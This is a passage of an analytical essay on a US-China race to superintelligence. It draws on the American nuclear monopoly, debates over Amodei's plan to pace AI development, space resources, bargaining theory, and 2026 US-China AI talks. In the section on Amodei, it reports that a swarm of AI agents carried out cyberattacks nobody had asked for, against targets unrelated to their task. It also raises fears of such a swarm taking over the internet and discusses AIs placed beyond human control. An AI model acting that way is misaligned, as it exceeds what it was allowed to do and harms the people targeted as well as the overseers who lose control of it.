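Some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. But a company's plan is not a national programme, and the available evidence suggests that Chinese leaders do not yet hold the beliefs that would make an early attack attractive. That evidence may be incomplete, since a secret government project might leave few public traces.

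Their caution may depend on their doubts about the technology. If those doubts prove wrong, Delaney warns, an American superintelligence could take China by surprise. A surprise late in an intelligence explosion might leave China too weak to respond. If it came earlier, the Chinese government, which had expected to follow at its own pace, might have only weeks to choose between sabotage, negotiation and accepting American dominance.

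## What a leader can do before its rival catches up

The leader has to decide what to do with an advantage that may soon disappear. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first US atomic test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The monopoly was weaker than most people thought at the time. The US government later declassified the size of its stockpile:

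| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg, who worked from declassified military papers, found that these bombs were also hard to use. In mid-1948 all fifty were unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty bombers could carry them. The monopoly was therefore least useful in its early years, and by the time the United States had enough bombs for a heavy attack, the Soviet Union was about to get its first.

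American officials disagreed about how long their lead in nuclear weapons would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, advised that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. The CIA's declassified estimates from July 1948 and July 1949 fell in between, giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the CIA repeated its estimate that 1953 was the most likely date, although an American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test.

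Groves was optimistic largely because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the high-grade uranium ore they knew of, and he thought the Soviet Union had too little of its own. Soviet engineers made do with poorer ore from Central Asia and uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a design of its own that was lighter and more powerful. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so perfect secrecy might have stretched the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

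The United States also tried to negotiate. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls to follow, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

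In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so a more generous offer might have failed too. And if an agreement had later collapsed, the United States would still have known how to build bombs, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work.

### Why the United States did not attack

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In a memorandum of January 1946, Groves wrote that a realistic country would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of anyone else who tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. The mathematician John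 von Neumann wanted to attack at once. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* calls his plan viable at least in theory, since it could have preserved American nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen.

The plan was probably not viable even in theory. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States also knew little about where the Soviet bomb plants were, so it could not count on destroying them.

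Officials had moral objections too. NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because it would not make the Soviet Union give in and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. That September, President Truman told the country that such wars were the weapon of dictators. The Air Force had just suspended General Orvil Anderson for publicly suggesting that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

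The false forecasts may have helped to keep the peace. A government that expected its nuclear monopoly to last until 1953 felt little pressure to attack in 1948. After the Soviet test proved the forecasts wrong, more officials took an interest in preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that this interest was more common in the early 1950s than historians had assumed. By then an attack risked nuclear retaliation, at least against America's allies.

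### What the monopoly won

In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, made jokes about it and conceded nothing. The American nuclear monopoly did not loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

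That June the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied the city for almost eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred him from starting the blockade. It may have deterred him from shooting down the planes, though he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

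Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. The clearest benefit to the United States was that it could promise to defend Western Europe while keeping a fairly small army.

The American lead in nuclear bombs kept growing after the monopoly ended. By 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. In the terms used for AI, the follower had reached a dangerous level of capability while the gap widened.

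A leader in superintelligence might be in a stronger position than the United States was during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It could copy its AI as soon as it had enough chips, whereas the United States had to make plutonium slowly. Its AI might also find the rival's laboratories. But the leader would probably have much less than four years before its rival caught up, and the rival would already have nuclear weapons.

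### The options

Branwen asked "Then what?" and suggested some possible answers. A government could hack China's AI programmes on a massive scale, ask the UN both to ban rival AGIs and to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license its AI to China to buy it off, or do nothing. A leader could also deny chips to its rival or negotiate a halt on both sides.

Adler thinks a good outcome for the United States might require *containment*, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain capabilities. China would also have to *verifiably yield*, so that the United States could be confident China had stopped trying to reach them. Otherwise, China might overtake the United States later or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up.

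Adler's example of a weaker AI that only occasionally disrupts American nuclear command shows why he wants containment. Even a small chance of disruption adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, fifty attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. China has the same interest in keeping some kinds of AI out of American hands.

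| Option | What it needs | How long it must last | What could provoke war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the rival to stop | Knowing where its projects are, and surviving retaliation | As long as the rival can rebuild | The attack, or the rival's fear of one |
| Deny it inputs | The cooperation of suppliers, and good security | Until the rival can make or replace the inputs | A rival that sees its last chance passing |
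| Negotiate a verified halt | Inspections that both sides accept | As long as superintelligence is too dangerous to build | A suspected breach |
| Share benefits or technology | Something the rival values more than its own programme | As long as the rival could restart | A threat to cut the rival off |
| Accept parity and prepare | Defences that are ready in time | As long as the rivalry lasts | A false alarm, or second thoughts by the leader |

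One successful attack would only delay a rival. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Saddam Hussein responded by committing to a much larger secret programme. A rival state that lost its data centres would still have its researchers and most of its files, and it would probably hide and disperse whatever it built next. If each attack set it back a year, the leader would have to strike again every year, knowing less each time about where to aim.

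Denying a rival inputs is less violent, and the United States already does it through chip export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But a rival may find worse materials good enough, as Groves's experience with uranium suggests. Denial can also lead to war. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off most of its oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years, and in December they attacked. Chips are less urgent than oil, because a country that cannot buy new ones can keep using those it has. A chip embargo would become more like the oil embargo if the rival thought the next few months would be decisive.

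In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using denial as a bargaining tool. They think China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get limits that bind both countries. Unlike a permanent embargo, this gives China a way to end the pressure. The threat would stop working once China no longer needed the goods.

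A verified halt would be easier to arrange before anyone had superintelligence, because both states could stop at about the same time. If the leader already had it, a halt would preserve its monopoly, and the rival would object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. Methods for checking that a country is not building AGI barely exist, according to Adler, who wants much more investment in them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to start preparing ways to verify an agreement.

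That dialogue is still modest. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes exchanges on how to test models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but no commitment to slow down. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi agreed on the channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The economics writer Noah Smith sees another obstacle, arguing in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China also has to become properly scared of AI.

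The leader could instead try to make catching up unnecessary. It might give its rival medicines, cheap energy or access to its AI in return for an end to the rival's own programme. The rival would then depend on deliveries that nobody could force the leader to continue, which is the commitment problem again, this time on the leader's side. Handing over the AI itself would solve that problem, but the leader could not take it back. Nuclear history gives some reason for caution. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

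### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that agreed not to compete. At best, he hoped, this might make the coalition's lead last, in an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. After 1991, however, Russia kept its nuclear weapons and later invaded its neighbours, and China grew into a stronger rival than the Soviet Union had been. In January 2026, Semafor reported that Amodei still wanted democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies.

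By September he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, against targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

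- AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. Bauschard explains that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) reports that Amodei told CBS the world should eventually agree on a speed limit, but that he did not know whether this was possible because the military advantages of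 being ahead were so great.

The plan answers Branwen's question better than most. The leader would use its lead to make AI safe, which doesn't require attacking anyone. But the lead may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but China's public models are only about three to seven months behind.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage is computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could slow to its rival's pace and stay level. Work that would have taken it a year would take 1.9 years, leaving nearly eleven extra months for safety. Even without counting the existing lead,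 that is close to the lower end of what Amodei wants. The extra time depends on chip controls holding, on China not pooling the computing power of several companies, and, as Parrack notes, on security that keeps China from stealing the lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be far too short. He expects safety to take many years of slower progress, which would be feasible for the United States only if China agreed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

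Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That delay would fit within the present American lead, but it is a small fraction of the time that either Amodei or Lifland's group thinks necessary. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it throughout.

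Other critics think any slowdown goes too far. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) called the plan a gift to China. They have a point if superintelligence would be easy to control, because a leader that slowed down would give up part of its advantage for nothing. But the first state to build superintelligence may not win if it is hard to control.

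Chinese critics objected that Amodei wanted to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. The state-backed *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's help, yet asks Washington to restrict China's chips and computing. Even if this criticism is propaganda, the plan has a real weakness, because China has little reason to help with the third step if the first two preserve an American lead. The United States might still be able to trade its export controls for China's consent, but Amodei wants to keep them.

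Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why AI companies should police themselves at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. Amodei partly addresses this in his later essay, where he proposes legislation and would let the government block dangerous models.

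### Preparing for a rival that catches up

The United States could also assume in its planning that its lead will not last. Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. It would also try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country got there first, and keep as many options open as possible. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

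Their model is how the United States and the Soviet Union made nuclear rivalry more stable. In the 1950s each worried that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground. Later both had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, so neither had to fire first in a crisis.

Rideout appeals to a leader mainly because it does not require a correct forecast. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, such a plan would have served the United States better than the CIA's estimate that the bomb would probably come in 1953. Rideout is also the least provocative option, because a rival loses little when the leader protects its power grid and repairs its software. Some defences, though, are harder to distinguish from preparations for an attack. A missile shield, for example, would also help a leader that wanted to strike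 first.

But preparation can be slow, and it has to finish before the rival catches up. The first American submarine with ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960, eleven years after the first Soviet nuclear test. A leader six months ahead would have to begin long before it had superintelligence, then rely on its AI to speed up the rest. Rideout also doesn't slow AI development, so it gives no extra time to anyone who fears losing control of AI. And if superintelligence could overwhelm any defence, resilience would not protect the state that came second.

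A state with more computing power would still have an advantage over a rival whose AI was just as good. By Parrack's figures, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China with equally good models. If China used half its computing for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China. A leader that accepted parity in software could keep this kind of advantage for as long as it stayed ahead in chips.

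### Whether a leader could stay alone for ever

Could a leader keep its rival from ever building superintelligence without lasting coercion or the rival's consent?

Secrecy would not be enough to keep the lead. Without spies, the Soviet Union would still have built a bomb, only a year or two later than it did, and a rival that knows superintelligence is possible will keep looking for the method. Growing faster than the rival would not be enough either. In Davidson's model of two economies, the smaller one eventually reaches every level the larger one has passed, unless somebody interferes. A single attack, as in Iraq, would leave the rival able to start again.

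Denial gets harder with time, because training an AI of a given ability takes less computing every year. If the first superintelligence takes 10²⁸ operations to train, nearly ten million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about a month. At the present rate of improvement, sixfold a year, about 1,250 chips could do the same training in a month five years later. Efficiency cannot improve at that rate forever, but the leader would have to look for smaller and smaller projects, and missing one might let a rival catch up.

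A superintelligence might make the search easy. It could watch the rival's factories, power lines and networks, and disable anything suspicious. This might work for a very long time and use few of the leader's resources. But it would be coercion, so the rival would have a reason to resist for as long as it lasted, and the leader would have to keep control of its own AI for that whole time.

West Germany and Japan show how consent can replace force. The Allies defeated and occupied both countries, and at first neither was free to build nuclear weapons. Both later renounced them by treaty, although their industries could have made them. They had American protection, and most of their citizens did not want the bomb. Few people would expect China to accept such an arrangement, and the Allies had to win a world war before they could offer it.

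Without its rival's consent, a leader can delay the rival but cannot expect to stop it permanently. Permanent containment would also have to survive every change of government in the leading state, and the United States has not kept even its chip controls steady for four years. A long delay could still be valuable if the leader used it to make its AI safe and repair its defences.

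## When both states have superintelligence

If the leader cannot stop its rival, or chooses not to, and both states end up with equally good AI, they could still be unequal in other ways. The early leader may still have more chips and robots, and it may own much of the rest of the world. In the Forethought article on outgrowing the world, Davidson wonders whether American AI companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories and machines. This advantage would be insecure, because other governments could seize property on their territory. Resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, might be easier to keep.

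### Claiming the solar system

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A state that captured one ten-thousandth of that output would have over 200,000 times the energy that Earth gets from sunlight. If it could also find enough raw materials, it could run far more AI and machinery than a rival confined to one planet.

Davidson argues that an advantage in such resources could outlast the technical lead that won it. Suppose a leader has 90 percent of world output when it reaches the limits of technology, and uses that position to take 90 percent of the solar system's resources. The other countries could later learn everything the leader knows and together still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

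Davidson is unsure whether a modest lead would win a country most of the resources in space. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of them, particularly if others resisted because they foresaw that they would be helpless once it had everything. Expanding into space would then preserve the country's lead without enlarging it. But being first might bring an extra advantage, and the country might also convince others that it would respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to resist.

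Much depends on how quickly machines in space could multiply. Suppose each state sends up the same number of self-replicating robots, but the follower launches six months later. Both groups double at the same steady rate until nothing is left to claim.

| Time the robots take to double | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 59% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 98% |

Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the number of robots and factories would double in about a year, and he thinks more advanced technology could cut the doubling time to weeks. A six-month lead would therefore give a state only a modest advantage in an early scramble for outer space, but could let it take nearly everything in a later one.

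This assumes that the follower does not interfere. It could threaten the leader's launch sites or demand a share in advance. The leader might well promise it 40 percent to avoid a war, but the commitment problem would arise again, because the follower would have to trust the leader to stop at 60 percent once the leader's robots were everywhere.

Space law would restrain the leader only a little. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim, use or occupation, so neither state could lawfully annex Mercury. But the treaty does not clearly forbid a state to mine minerals and keep them. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the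 common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty states have joined it, and neither the United States nor China has.

The law on sunlight is even less clear. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun would not occupy any planet, but a state that filled all the best orbits might be appropriating them by use. No court could make it stop, and any state can leave the Outer Space Treaty after a year's notice. The treaty would still give the follower grounds to object and perhaps a starting point for negotiating shares.

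### Reasons to expect peace

However they divide space, the two states would still have to avoid a war on Earth. Rendall and colleagues list several ways AGI might help them. Rapid growth could ease tensions and remove much of the scarcity that countries fight over. It would also give both sides more to lose. But some disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, are about things that growth cannot multiply. When Xi Jinping met Trump in November 2026, he urged the United States to do the right thing on Taiwan. Each state might also want a larger share of the world's power just so that the other could not dominate it.

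AI might also help governments understand each other. In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that crises usually escalate because each side misreads the other's signals and limits. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. An AGI could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or warn a government that its sanctions might backfire. States could build their own systems and agree on common ways of testing them, so that their forecasts partly converged, though Kreps does not expect them to share a single system.

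Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secret one. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps worries mainly about governments misjudging each other, and Brundage about the results of building AI carelessly. If both states had reached superintelligence safely, much of Brundage's worry would be resolved, but not all of Kreps's conditions would hold. She assumes enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, and admits that a state might prefer secrecy if it thought this would help it deceive its rival.

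Better forecasts would do less to prevent wars that don't result from misunderstanding. As Powell argued about Britain in 1939, a government may fight because it knows what its rival wants. If an AI could work out the most a rival would concede, its owner could demand that much, so the rival would try to mislead the AI.

Monitoring is another possible benefit. Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, so Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. A superintelligent inspector might also help by protecting each state's secrets. It could examine a rival's data centre, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then be erased. But both states would first have to trust the inspector,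 and each would suspect one the other had built.

### Promises that AI could make binding

If AI could make promises binding, a rising state could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies a simple version of this, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate without needing a court or repeated dealings, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

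States would find this much harder. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers, and researchers cannot yet predict its behaviour from them. A government could also show its rival one AI and put another in charge, or order the first to break its promise. To prevent that, the two states might build an AI together and give it control of something both valued, such as part of their weapons or industry. But an AI that could punish a superpower and that neither state could switch off would be outside human control by design, and a mistake in building it might be impossible to correct.

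Binding commitments can also make threats more credible. Rendall and colleagues note that such commitments would create opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. A state could instruct its AI to attack unless its rival surrendered some territory, and leave itself no way to cancel the order. The rival might give in if it believed this, but the two states would fight if the rival had already bound its own AI never to give in.

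Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Whoever commits first can force the others to adapt, so each party has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about what the others might do. Superintelligences could think much faster than governments, but they would still be under pressure to commit early because each would face an opponent that thinks just as fast.

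### Why very capable parties may fail to agree

Two superintelligences might still fail to find a deal, even though war would leave both worse off. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines this problem by drawing on Fearon's explanations for wars between states. More intelligence does not by itself remove private information, make promises credible, or determine which of many possible deals the two parties should choose.

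Fearon's example of dividing $100, where fighting is worth $30 to each side, illustrates the last difficulty. Suppose one side has the larger population and thinks fairness entitles it to at least $60. The other thinks that equals should share equally, and insists on $50. If both have bound themselves to these demands, they fight and get $30 each. They fight because they committed themselves to different ideas of a fair deal, not because either made an error of logic or misjudged the other's strength.

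In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny, Clifton and colleagues reported a similar problem in experiments with AI agents. Methods that normally teach agents to cooperate could fail when the game had several good outcomes and the agents favoured different ones. Agents that could adapt to more than one idea of fairness cooperated significantly more. But an agent that accepts any standard of fairness gives others a reason to choose one that favours themselves. The agents were far simpler than a superintelligence, but this trade-off does not depend on their simplicity.

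Advanced AI may be better at reaching agreements when each side has private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse parties that can withhold a secret unless the other is bound not to exploit it. Under the right conditions, this makes efficient agreements possible. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, for example, a Japanese AI could have shown Japan's secret plan of attack to a Russian AI that could use it in setting the terms of peace but could not pass it to the Russian army. This again depends on AIs whose promises others can check.

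States could also agree in advance on how to settle clashing demands, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whose demand to accept. That would avoid a war, but each state would then have less to fear from a clash and more reason to make an extreme demand. A workable rule would have to settle disputes with little harm and without rewarding the states that caused them.

### Reasons to expect war

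Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, so governments might hand more decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launches could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. Two equal states would have less reason to take that risk, but either might take it if it feared that its rival could strike before its own leaders could respond.

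The AI in charge might also be less capable than its owner thought. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI programmed to treat opponents as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A superintelligent AI should understand people better, but a government might automate its weapons before it has a superintelligence and then keep the old system.

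Two equally strong states could still each expect to win a war, because each may misjudge the other's AI. In Fearon's $100 example, where fighting costs each side $20, no split satisfies both if each puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. If their real chances are even, both must be overestimating their own by more than 20 percentage points. An error that large is easier to imagine with AI than with armies facing each other across a border, since a state may not know how many AI copies its rival runs or what weapons they have designed.

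Hidden cyberattacks would add to the confusion, because each state might have planted code in the other's command network and be counting on it to work. Such code loses its value once the rival finds it. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, the rival would more likely than not find the code within seven months. A state that relied on the code would have a reason to strike while it still worked, even if the two states' other forces were changing at the same pace.

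Even if the second state caught up, the two might not stay level. One of them could discover a better way to build AI, or start a space industry that doubled every month. Either would begin another shift in power and create a new reason for preventive war. Equality would be more stable once technology approached its limits, because there would be fewer discoveries left to upset it. It would also be more stable if both states kept a secure second-strike capability.

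### How more investment changes attack and defence

The danger also depends on whether the new weapons favour attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both cases, more investment favoured the attacker at first and then, at high enough levels, the defender. An invader can march through gaps in a small army's line, but not once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front.

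A simplified cyberattack with invented numbers shows how the reversal happens. Suppose a command network contains ten undiscovered flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately, and each unit of effort gives a side a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw it has not already found. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it knows of at least one that the defender has missed.

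| Effort by each side | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 1% | 10% |
| 1 unit | 10% | 61% |
| 7 units | 52% | 94% |
| 22 units | 90% | 61% |
| 44 units | 99% | 9% |

When both sides put equal effort into searching for flaws, the attacker's chance of finding one that the defender has missed rises and then falls as that effort grows. If both search very little, the attacker usually finds nothing. With seven units of effort each, the attacker will almost certainly find a flaw that the defender has missed. After a very thorough search, both sides know about nearly every flaw, and the defender has repaired them.

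Superintelligence could make such searches easy enough for two equal states to reach the last row of the table, so their networks might be safer than those governments have today. But they would pass through the dangerous middle rows first. A larger network would take longer to secure. With 1,000 flaws, an attacker would still be almost certain to get in at 44 units of effort, and each side would need about 110 units to bring the risk below 1 percent. The states would also keep writing new software, with new flaws in it.

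Other weapons may never favour the defender in this way. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI could help states or small groups invent biological weapons. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, while the defender may have to detect it, develop a vaccine and produce enough for everyone. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects the spread of such weapons to small groups to be more dangerous than war between great powers. That spread would give two equal states a common enemy, but it could also start a war between them if one blamed the other for an attack that neither had ordered.

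### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments began to discuss some of these dangers in 2026. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so American documents that use the term are not only about the far stronger AI it usually means. On 24 September, as Xi visited the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

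Even so, by the end of the visit they had agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

The September accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in wording. The differences after the November meeting in Shenzhen matter more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in an interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but China's account does not mention one (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

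| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| November | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in November on minimum guardrails for AI safety.

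Bessent described the military agreement inconsistently, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in major military actions. The second rule would leave a great deal to AI, including many of the small clashes that might grow into a crisis. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. China may have accepted it privately, but a promise it never made in public would be easier to abandon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

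For two equal powers, the incident channel would be most useful when an AI did something its government had not ordered. If American agents attacked Chinese power stations by mistake, Washington could explain at once. Beijing might not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation. The message would be more convincing if it included something China could check, such as the agents' instructions or a way to shut them down. As Berkowitz notes, the governments have not made clear which incidents would call for a warning or what they would tell each other.

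A rule requiring human approval could slow a crisis and prevent a war started by a machine's mistake. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a state could require approval in peacetime and remove the requirement with a software update when a crisis began. Each side would know that the other could gain speed by cheating. Even if both sides complied, an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would contribute very little.

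Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a planned exchange of methods for testing AI. It might help each government judge what the other's models could do, though it would help less if both kept their best military systems out of the tests. None of the steps would limit a new shift in power. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. AsiaOne reported that in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

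Keeping people in charge also conflicts with using AI to make promises binding. An AI can bind a government only if the government cannot overrule it. If the AI had to use force against a state that broke its promise, it would start a major military action without a human decision, which Bessent says the two leaders ruled out. The states could still use AI to detect a breach, but people would have to decide how to respond, and each government would have to guess what the other would decide.
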